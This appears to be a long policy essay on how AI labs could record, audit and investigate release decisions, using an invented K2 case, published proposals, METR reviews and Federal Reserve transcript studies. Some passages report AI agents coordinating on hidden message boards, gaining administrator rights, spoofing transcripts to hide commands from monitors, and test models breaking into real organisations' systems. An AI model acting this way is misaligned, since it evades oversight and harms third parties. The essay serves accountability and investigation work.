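Evaluators also need to be able to make mistakes in private. The FDA's drug centre, CDER (1996), treats a scientific review as the reviewer's own work and lets reviewers discard their early drafts. A lab could likewise let evaluators discard a draft until they send it to someone else.

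Spoken advice needs a note only when somebody relies on it. Two sentences are usually enough, but the person who gave the advice should see them. The FDA requires an employee who writes down a colleague's views for the file to give that colleague a copy. If Sam Altman had sent OpenAI's lawyers a note of what he believed they had told him about GPT-4 Turbo, they could have corrected it the same day.

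The reason for withdrawing a guess matters more than the guess itself. An evaluator who finds a bug in the scoring has good grounds to change her mind. Morton Thiokol's managers withdrew their advice against launching Challenger while their engineers still objected. The FDA's device centre, CDRH, wants the file to record differences of opinion even when staff have settled them by discussion. If a lab did this, its entry for the scoring bug would be short, and its entry for a change of mind that followed a call from a manager would be much more revealing.

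### What to keep at each stage, and why

The file should open with the test plan and the threshold, dated before the first result. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, where researchers must write down in advance what will count as success, because otherwise they could adjust the threshold to fit the result. The plan should also include how many attempts the model gets, how long it has and which tools it can use. A score of 60% with one attempt at each task is not equivalent to 60% with three.

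A lab should record every change to the scope or length of the testing, along with who asked for it and why. These exchanges are easy to lose because they look like scheduling. Rosenbacke and colleagues want records to cover such early choices, including which evaluations the lab ran and which incidents it classed as minor, because a release may be only the last of hundreds of decisions.

The record of a test result must include its uncertainty. Some of this is statistical, because the same model might do better or worse on a different set of similar tasks. The rest comes from weaknesses in the test, such as too little time, which statistical analysis won't detect. The record must also identify the exact version of the model tested. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that auditors use cryptography to check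 that the version a company tested is the one it deployed. This requires a record of the tested version's digital fingerprint.

A lab should keep warnings in the writer's own words, because a summary such as "concerns about elicitation" could mean anything from a quibble to a serious flaw. It should also record who received each warning and what they did in response. Documents in an FDA file must show everyone who received a copy. If OpenAI had kept such a list when it discovered the agents' message board in June 2026, it might have noticed before the July outage that the leaders responsible for such incidents were missing from the list.

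A record of the committee's questions and the answers shows what its members knew, and sometimes what nobody thought to ask. It need not be word for word. A reader learns far more from one line, such as "Asked how many timed-out tasks the model might have solved; the evaluator said perhaps all eight", than from "the committee discussed elicitation".

The lab should keep the safety committee's recommendation exactly as the committee sent it, including any conditions. If the committee replaced an earlier recommendation, the lab should keep both.

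Dissenters should write their own objections, as AS 1215 expects of auditors, and the file should include the reply and whether they still disagree. Gomez and colleagues propose that an auditor check unredacted board and committee minutes for deployments that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. This is a good check, but a lab that never records dissent would easily pass it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the lab record whether it accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge, which would at least show which ones got no response.

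The record of a decision should state who made it, when, and the real reasons for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the justification of a deployment as documenting and validating the reasoning for going ahead, based on the results of risk evaluation. The record should also include commercial reasons. If a launch date influenced the decision but the record contains only safety arguments, later readers will wonder why people accepted such weak arguments.

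The name also means less if the person merely approved what an AI system proposed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that labs disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for humans and how they stop those humans from rubber-stamping AI agents' proposals. A decision record could note whether an AI system drafted the proposal or the summary, and what the person checked before agreeing.

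A condition such as "rerun the tests within a month" needs someone responsible for it, a deadline, a description of what will count as proof, and a consequence if the lab doesn't meet it. It may also need staff and computers. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), makes leadership responsible for resourcing additional work on safeguards, so the record should name the executive who will supply the resources as well as the evaluator who will do the work. The proof should go into the same file so that readers can check whether the lab did what it promised.

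When a leader overrides a recommendation, the record should show the recommendation next to the decision and explain the difference. This includes small changes, such as when an executive accepts a committee's advice but doubles the deadline for a rerun, because the shorter deadline may be why the committee agreed.

Finally, the lab should keep the slides or memo that the board received, and a note of how executives answered the directors' questions. Someone who wants to know whether the directors could have stepped in needs to see what they were told at the time, rather than a summary that an executive wrote after something went wrong.

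### An invented decision record

The lab, people and numbers in this example are invented. The lab wants to know how well its new model can hack. It plans to give the model 200 tasks and three attempts at each, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model would reach the capability threshold by solving 120 tasks, or 60%. Then the lab brings the launch forward by a week, so the evaluators have time for only one attempt at each task. The model solves 114 tasks, or 57%.

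For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, a rough 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is 0.57 ± 1.96 × 0.035, or about 50% to 64%. This treats the 200 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks. The interval includes the threshold even though it accounts only for chance variation from sampling.

It does not account for the missing attempts, which could only have raised the score. The model failed 86 tasks and needed to pass six more to reach 120. If each extra attempt had just a 4% chance of success, two more attempts at every failed task would add between six and seven passes on average.

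An evaluator points this out and objects to describing the result as below the threshold. The summary that goes up to the chief executive reads, in full, "Cyber: below threshold". As a comparison of 114 with 120, this is correct. A full decision record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release model K2, version 118 (fingerprint in the log), to 300 business customers on 12 March |
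| Decided by | Hale, chief executive, 11 March |
| Test plan, 10 February | 200 hacking tasks, three attempts each. Threshold: 120 solved (60%). Outside experts thought a model below this level would struggle against a defended network |
| Changes, 4 March | One attempt per task instead of three. Moss (product) asked for this to meet the earlier launch date; Park (evaluation lead) agreed |
| Result, 7 March | 114 solved (57%); 95% interval about 50–64%. Effect of the missing attempts unknown. Log attached |
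| Warning, 8 March | Ellis (evaluator) to Park: "We set 60% for three attempts. Six more out of 86 gets us there. I wouldn't call this below threshold." |
| Reply, 9 March | Park: few of the failures looked close, but Park has read only 20 of the 86 transcripts. Ellis still disagrees |
| Committee questions, 10 March | Novak (chair): how long would the other attempts take? Park: five days. Grant (member): could we withdraw access if the score reaches 60%? Moss: yes, within an hour |
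| Recommendation, 10 March | Release with a filter that blocks hacking requests. Finish the attempts by 18 March |
| Dissent and reply | Grant: wait for the attempts, because nobody has tested the filter against determined users. Novak: the lab has checked the identity of all 300 customers. Grant still disagrees |
| What the chief executive saw | 10 March: "Cyber: below threshold", drafted by an AI system and approved by Park. 11 March: all the entries from "Test plan" to "Dissent and reply", before deciding |
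| Reasons | Hale: "We may be over the line and won't know for two weeks. I accept that because few people have access and we can switch it off. Waiting would also cost us the Arden contract." |
| Departure from recommendation | Hale moved the deadline from 18 to 25 March because another project needs the computers. Grant objects |
| Condition | Park finishes the attempts by 25 March; Hale supplies the computers. Proof: log and new score. If the score reaches 120 or Park misses the deadline, Moss withdraws access that day |
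| What the board saw, 12 March | Slide attached, with the score, interval, missing attempts, Grant's dissent and new deadline |
| Copies | Everyone named above. Each has confirmed the entry for their own words |
| Later entry, 24 March | Park: attempts finished, 118 solved (59%). Access continues |

An investigator with only the summary would know that one number was smaller than another. From the record, she can also see that the lab weakened the test after setting the threshold, and that it did so to launch sooner. Ellis explained the consequence three days before the decision, and Hale understood it well enough to repeat it, so she doesn't have to guess what Hale knew when she judges whether he was reckless or sensible.

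The entry on what the chief executive saw is probably the most valuable in the table. If Hale had approved the release on 10 March after seeing only the summary, that entry would contain three words, and the investigator would question Park, who approved those words, instead of Hale.

The model still fell short of the threshold after all the attempts, so Ellis's fear did not come true. Her objection stays in the file because it could have changed the decision on 11 March. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge Hale's decision by whether people disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic, whatever the outcome. Park reports the new score in a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged, which is how the FDA treats completed documents.

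The record cannot prove that Hale understood the risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that others, including auditors, should be able to assess decision-makers' understanding. Asking executives to write their reasons in their own words is an easy way to begin, although an assistant or an AI system could write them instead. Novak could also ask Hale in person what the biggest uncertainty was and note the answer.

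### Three published proposals

Researchers have published several formats that would capture parts of this record, but none has been tested at an AI lab to see whether later readers could use it to reconstruct a decision.

The closest is the decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026. Its five stages cover the source of the evidence, any objections raised before the decision, the person who made it, the chance of stopping or reversing it, and the outcome. Asking whether a decision can be reversed is a useful addition to the usual lists. Hale's case depends heavily on being able to reverse the decision, since he accepts the risk partly because Moss can withdraw access within an hour. A lab that had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could not make that argument.

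The public would get a summary of each record, saying who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The summary would leave out the challengers' names so that a junior employee could object without being exposed in public. An independent supervisor would read the full record, including the names and the evidence. The lab could withhold other material from the summary only if it stated why and for how long, and it could never hide the existence of the record. In the invented case, outsiders would learn that Hale released the model despite a challenge, but not that the challenge came from Ellis and Grant.

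No lab has such a supervisor yet. Rosenbacke and colleagues envision a team inside each lab with independent funding and the power to halt certain actions. The outside assessors now working at OpenAI have much less power. Until such a team exists, a lab would have to choose someone else to read the full record, perhaps a board committee.

The five stages also have no separate place for several items that matter in Hale's case: a threshold fixed in advance, a change to the test, and the uncertainty of a score. Rosenbacke and colleagues do ask elsewhere for reviews to be defined before they start. A lab could therefore fill in all five stages and still describe the evidence as "below threshold". The researchers concede that the theories behind their measures do not establish that the measures will work. They also disclose that three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review.

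An older proposal, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020), describes an internal audit for AI products, designed before labs had safety frameworks. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Each stage produces its own documents. These include a social impact assessment, a map of who worked on the system, records of attempts to make it fail, and a plan for fixing what the auditors find. The paper illustrates the method with a fictional consultancy and two fictional clients, one wanting software to screen for child abuse and the other a smile detector for photo booths.

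Some of this would transfer well. The map of participants records what each person contributed, so that an investigator knows whom to ask. Auditors also begin with a checklist of the documents they expect, and can require the product team to write any that are missing. A late document is better than none, but it should show when it was actually written. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in checklists, because people tick them without thinking. Park would have revealed more if asked "How did you decide when to stop testing?" instead of "Is testing complete?"

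The method was built to check a product against a company's ethical principles, and most of its documents describe the product, the people it affects and the ways it might fail. An ethics board also documents its views, but the method is less useful for recording what happened between Ellis's warning and Hale's approval. Raji and colleagues also acknowledged that AI companies develop systems quickly and in repeated rounds, which makes them harder to audit than industries that plan everything on paper first.

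A safety case starts instead with the developer's argument for going ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what safe enough means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which all this holds. A team at the lab writes the case, another reviews it, and leadership reads it before deciding.

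This format might have exposed the flaw in the invented test before Ellis found it. The case for releasing K2 would rest on what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, the claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. One step in that argument would be that K2 solves fewer than 120 tasks when given three attempts at each. Someone would have had to cite evidence for that step, and the lab had none, because it had given K2 only one attempt at each task.

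Recording the scope would also let a reader in 2028 tell whether the reasons for a 2027 release still applied. For example, a safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and requires a new case once improvements exceed that margin.

But a safety case argues for one side, and its four parts have no natural place for the Arden contract, Grant's dissent or the week that Hale added to the deadline. The reviewers' criticisms may end up in a separate document or disappear as the authors revise the text to answer them. Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep updating the case throughout a system's life, so the lab would also have to save each version. Otherwise, an investigator who needs the version Hale read on 11 March might find only the improved one from June.

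Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the industries that already use them, such as nuclear power and aviation, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics think safety cases can create false confidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* adds the newer concern that AI systems can now generate documents that look coherent even if no one involved understands the argument. OpenAI recently adopted safety cases, which may eventually provide better evidence if the company lets outsiders compare them with what its evaluators and executives told one another at the time.

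## How does an auditor or investigator use the records, and why should they be believed?

An investigator examining the invented K2 release could start with what the lab told the public and work back to the evidence. She could also start with Ellis's warning and work forward to see who acted on it. Financial auditors work in both directions, checking some of the sales in a company's accounts against the original invoices to see whether the sales were real, and some invoices against the accounts to see whether the company left out any sales.

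### Working back from a claim and forward from a warning

Suppose K2's system card states that the model scored below the lab's threshold for hacking. The investigator finds the same wording in the summary for the chief executive, which is based on a result of 114 tasks solved. She counts the successes in the evaluation log and also gets 114. But the threshold comes from the test plan, which allowed three attempts at each task, and the log shows only one. The entry for 4 March records who agreed to the change and why. She now knows that the arithmetic is correct but the claim is poorly supported, and whom to ask about it.

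Working forward, she starts with Ellis's message of 8 March and notes who received it, what they did, and whether its meaning changed as it was passed on. She can follow it through the committee to Hale, who read the exchange before he decided. In the earlier fictional release, with fifty tasks, the same search would end in the chat channel, because no later document refers to the message there. An investigator who only worked back from that lab's 48% might therefore never see it.

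To work forward from the warnings, an investigator needs a list that the people under investigation did not choose. She could get one from the archive of the evaluators' channel or by asking each evaluator what worried them most.

Outsiders have already worked back from a lab's claims. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, along with a large amount of other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The nearest thing to a forward search is an account that OpenAI itself wrote of the signals its staff noticed between May and July.

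Nobody can follow every message, so investigators take samples. If 5% of a lab's written warnings went unanswered, a random sample of 59 warnings would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unanswered warning (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). But if a single message out of 3,000 was crucial, a random sample of 59 would have only about a 2% chance of including it. So the investigator should also read every record of certain kinds, such as results close to a threshold, late changes to a test, and decisions that departed from advice.

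Interviews help her interpret what she finds. Before showing Hale the file, she might ask him what he considered the biggest uncertainty, because afterwards he could repeat what he read. If she interviews Park and Ellis separately, she can compare their accounts with each other as well as with the documents. People also know things that nobody thought to put in the file. When outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, several OpenAI staff told them that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, before the period the researchers were studying.

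For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are especially useful if their authors wrote them before knowing that an outsider would be checking. Anthropic doesn't promise to show reviewers its staff's criticisms, but it has done something close at least once. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 Risk Report, the company supplied a draft of an internal review of that report and answered more than two dozen questions.

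### Four levels of assurance

A reviewer who reads one document can't be as confident as one who spends months inside a company, but both may call their work an independent review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | What the auditors rely on and can conclude | Can it be done now? |
|---|---|---|
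| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company, and mainly assess a particular system | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | They take still less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet |
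| AAL-4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Under the proposal, auditors should examine how a company makes safety decisions, and their access should include governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope and level of assurance. In the fictional release, an AAL-1 auditor might confirm the 48% score and question the time limit. At AAL-2, she would have good grounds to ask for the committee's minutes and the evaluator's messages, although a lab might argue that "governance records" covers only the minutes.

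Brundage and colleagues want the full audit report to go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public may get a summary. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so an audit should state the assumptions it depends on. For example, an auditor who approved K2 for 300 customers would need to say that the approval lapses if the lab opens access to everyone.

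The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four groups now assessing OpenAI from within. They know the work well, but their organisations could benefit if labs adopted the proposal. The paper does call for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation from auditors that do poor work.

Two recent METR reviews show how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The reviewers could test the report's reasoning but had no way to find evidence left out of it. The METR team that studied automated research at Anthropic received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according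 to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

That second team's problem was that Anthropic's redactions limited what it could tell the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would have shown other companies how to go faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave readers having to trust METR on points where they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic.

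### Auditors inside the company

A lab can also employ its own auditors. Schuett (2023) made an early case for this in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works, and reports to the board instead of to senior management. In the standard three-lines model that Schuett uses, the first line runs the business and manages its risks, the second advises and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit. An evaluation team that advises on a release is part of what the internal auditors would check.

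Internal auditors are permanent, so they could check every quarter what happened after a few of the warnings, without waiting for an accident. They could tell the directors in the fictional release about the eight unfinished tasks, and give evaluators somewhere to take a concern that their managers had dismissed. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they don't show that the auditors caused the improvement, and they did not cover AI labs. Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, that executives can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice.

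Gomez and colleagues have since described in more detail how a lab could set up such a team, and the European Code accepts a head of internal audit as one way to provide assurance to a board. The most visible change in 2026, however, was that labs began to bring in outsiders. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

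Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, the design of the models, and material covered by attorney-client privilege. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

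On these terms, METR might be able to follow an evaluator's warning to the chief executive. That would be much harder for the assessors at OpenAI, who reportedly cannot read its Slack messages. The exception for legal advice could still matter a great deal. If a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo arose at Anthropic, METR might not be allowed to see the lawyer's opinion on whether a model needed a safety review.

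Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure, and that six people can only sample what a lab produces. He is right about the numbers, but six people who choose their own samples can still find a lot. METR also lacks a bank regulator's legal powers, and Anthropic holds other evaluators to stricter terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs the company's approval to publish.

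OpenAI had tried a smaller version between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. Both had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

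### Six days investigating the Hugging Face attack

A separate team investigated the attack itself. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They describe their results and difficulties at length in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

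To check whether the second set was complete, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. However, many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they had only a little over 90% of what those agents did there. An auditor could test a lab's official file of staff messages the same way, by drawing messages from recipients' inboxes and looking for each one in the file.

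Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the researchers relied on AI agents to analyse them. One missed a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have caught them.

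OpenAI had agreed on seven questions with the investigators, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigators' remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards or its planned repairs. They could not independently check OpenAI's statement that agents first took control of the software store on 26 June. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not confirm its claims. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and the company had made the main model involved unavailable even to its own researchers.

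METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the cases it noted. METR also admitted that it had considered how its report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings. But an investigator who needs a lab's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, whatever records she receives.

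METR thinks an independent investigation that also looked for the causes of an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. To trace who at OpenAI knew about the message board, investigators would also need staff messages, on-call notes and different interviews.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. It started on 23 July with 141,006 runs in which its models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

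Anthropic could search these runs because it generally stores the transcripts of such tests. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two victims the company managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had kept only the scores, the break-ins might never have been discovered.

In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A rule that deleted transcripts after six months would have destroyed the transcript of the January run before anyone looked for it.

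Keeping the transcripts also allowed Anthropic to correct its July interpretation of the incidents, which is all that a summary written at the time would have preserved. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that the models had acted recklessly. It reached this view partly by restarting models from points within the old transcripts and changing the evidence they saw.

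The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could run such a search, and that even Anthropic did not find a January incident until August. As with OpenAI's Medicare break-in, the evidence was stored long before anyone noticed it.

The transcripts also can't show how the mistake happened. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. To find out who had promised to close it, or whether anybody had asked, an investigator would need the emails and setup instructions that passed between the two companies. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees as well as its transcripts.

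### What makes a record believable

A good record was written at the time, shows who wrote it, is complete, and has not changed since, though each of these is harder to ensure than it sounds.

Someone who writes a note before the outcome is known can't adjust it to fit that outcome. A typed date doesn't prove when someone wrote the note, so the system should add the time itself. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators had to estimate when each action happened, and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were good enough to reconstruct a hacking campaign lasting several days, but similar estimates might not settle whether an executive opened a warning ten minutes before or after approving a release.

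When people share an account, the log can't show which of them did something, only that it was somebody with the password. Attribution is also less clear when AI systems write for people, so an entry like K2's one-line summary should name both the system that drafted it and the person who approved it.

Labs can use several ordinary tools to protect records from later changes. The simplest is version history, which saves each edit to a document with its time and author. It would show who changed "eight tasks" to "some tasks" in the fictional memo. But an administrator may be able to delete the history, and anyone can paste the final text into a new document that doesn't include the earlier edits.

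Append-only storage lets people add entries but not alter or delete them before a set date. If Park finds a mistake in the score, he adds a correction and the old number remains. This is safer as long as the people whose decisions are in the file can't change the storage settings. Otherwise, an executive could tell an engineer to switch off the protection and then have entries deleted.

With a hash chain, an outsider can detect changes even if she doesn't trust whoever runs the storage. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, which works like a fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches the first one's. In a chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

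*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *entryₙ*)

Here is how it might work for part of the K2 record. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones. In the last column, someone has secretly changed Ellis's warning from "I wouldn't call this below threshold" to "I would call this below threshold".

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Result, 7 March | 4b9e | 4b9e |
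| Warning, 8 March | c207 | 81fa |
| Reply, 9 March | 5d63 | e19c |
| Recommendation, 10 March | a8f1 | 30d7 |

The later entries still have the same words, but their fingerprints differ because each depends on the one before. This gives little protection if the lab keeps the only copy of the chain, because whoever alters the warning can quickly recalculate the fingerprints that follow. The lab needs to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as an embedded evaluator. If the evaluator received "a8f1" on 10 March and recalculating it from the file in June gives "30d7", she knows someone has changed the file. She can learn practically nothing about the contents from the fingerprint, so the lab can send it without revealing secrets.

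The outside copy also shows that the entries existed by 10 March, but not that they were true or that Ellis wrote her warning on the 8th rather than the 9th.

AI agents may also tamper with a record while the computer is making it. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set. The examples it found were small, obvious experiments, and it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have exposed these false entries, because it detects only changes made after the system records an entry.

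The same agents could edit some log files on the machines where they were working, but correctly concluded that these were not the main record. A lab should record an agent's actions from a system that the agent cannot reach. OpenAI's message-board data did not have this protection. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, and OpenAI copied the data the next day. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages significantly, but could not rule it out.

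None of these tools can prove that a file is complete. If Ellis had phoned Park instead of writing to him, the version history would contain no suspicious edits, the append-only storage would show no deletions, and every fingerprint would match. An employee could also leave an awkward message out of the file before the lab calculated the first fingerprint. The tools protect only what people put into them, so a lab could truthfully call its archive tamper-proof even if its executives had kept all their important conversations out of it.

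To look for missing records, an investigator has to compare the file with something its keepers do not control or did not think to change. If the committee's calendar shows five meetings and the file has notes of four, she can ask about the fifth. Bills for computing time may show test runs missing from the log. Recipients may have kept messages that the sender deleted. Australia's government, for example, still had OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in and could release it to parliament. If two people spoke in a corridor and neither wrote anything down, there may be nothing to compare, and the investigator will have to ask them what they remember.

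## Do people speak less openly when their discussions are recorded?

Some people may talk in the corridor instead of writing because they know the lab keeps their messages. This is a serious objection to keeping more records, because records meant to help future investigators could lead to worse decisions now.

In the invented K2 release, Ellis told Park, "I wouldn't call this below threshold." If she had expected a journalist or an opposing lawyer to read that, she might have written that elicitation "may merit further consideration", which Park could easily have ignored. Park might have phoned her instead of replying, and nobody would know that he had read only 20 of the 86 transcripts. The committee might have asked questions mainly to look diligent in the minutes, and Hale might not have mentioned the Arden contract. The lab would have missed the warning while it could still act on it,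 and the investigator would have received a tidy but misleading file.

Records can also encourage too many objections. Evaluators who want to protect themselves might object in writing to every release, until executives can no longer tell which objections are serious.

Ilya Sutskever's disappearing email and the American brokers' WhatsApp messages show that people sometimes keep what they write out of the archive. We can't tell from either case how often people say nothing at all, and nobody seems to have measured that at an AI lab. The best measurements come from a committee of central bankers.

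### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. From the 1970s its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993 most of them discovered that the staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later agreed to do the same with new ones.

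Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had told Congress that publishing transcripts of its policy meetings would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his prediction by comparing what committee members said before and after they came to expect publication.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used computers to analyse the meetings from 1989 to 1997, focusing on the 19 people who were members when the news broke. At each meeting, members first gave their prepared views on the economy, then responded to Greenspan's proposal on interest rates. The table gives the average change per member after publication became likely.

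| What each member said | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up 10% (weak evidence) | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers cited | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members gave longer, more technical speeches and had fewer exchanges with one another. The Federal Reserve began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993 and might have removed short interjections, which may explain some of the fall in the number of statements.

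The economy also changed during these years, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members had less established reputations, so publication should have affected them more. In the discussion of interest rates, they reduced their questions and statements more than the veterans did, and became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan. In the discussion of the economy, they cited more numbers and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared more thoroughly.

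The evidence on how many numbers members cited is weaker than it looks. As a check, the researchers repeated the comparison as if the change had come in October 1990. The difference between newer members and veterans in numbers cited about the economy was 47.5%, almost as large as the 48.1% in the real comparison. It was not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to chance.

Hansen and colleagues also tried to measure whether the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of debate. After 1993, the topics that newer members raised were more likely to reappear in what their colleagues, including Greenspan, said at the next meeting. They conclude that newer members had become more influential and that the gain was probably at least as large as the loss. But newer members may instead have become better at guessing what Greenspan would want to discuss. The researchers also point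 out that their result doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved.

### Did publication silence dissent?

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had studied the same change earlier. They recorded whether each member spoke against Greenspan's proposal, and found that members did so less often after 1993, after allowing for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. In their model, the change had no effect on formal votes, which they had expected because the committee had always published its votes.

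The raw numbers are harder to interpret. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) counted 48 spoken disagreements among 325 opinions from voting members in 1989–92, and 27 among 320 in 1994–97. But dissenting votes fell even more, from 35 to 13. Votes were already public, so publishing transcripts should have had little direct effect on them. Something else may have made members more willing to agree with Greenspan.

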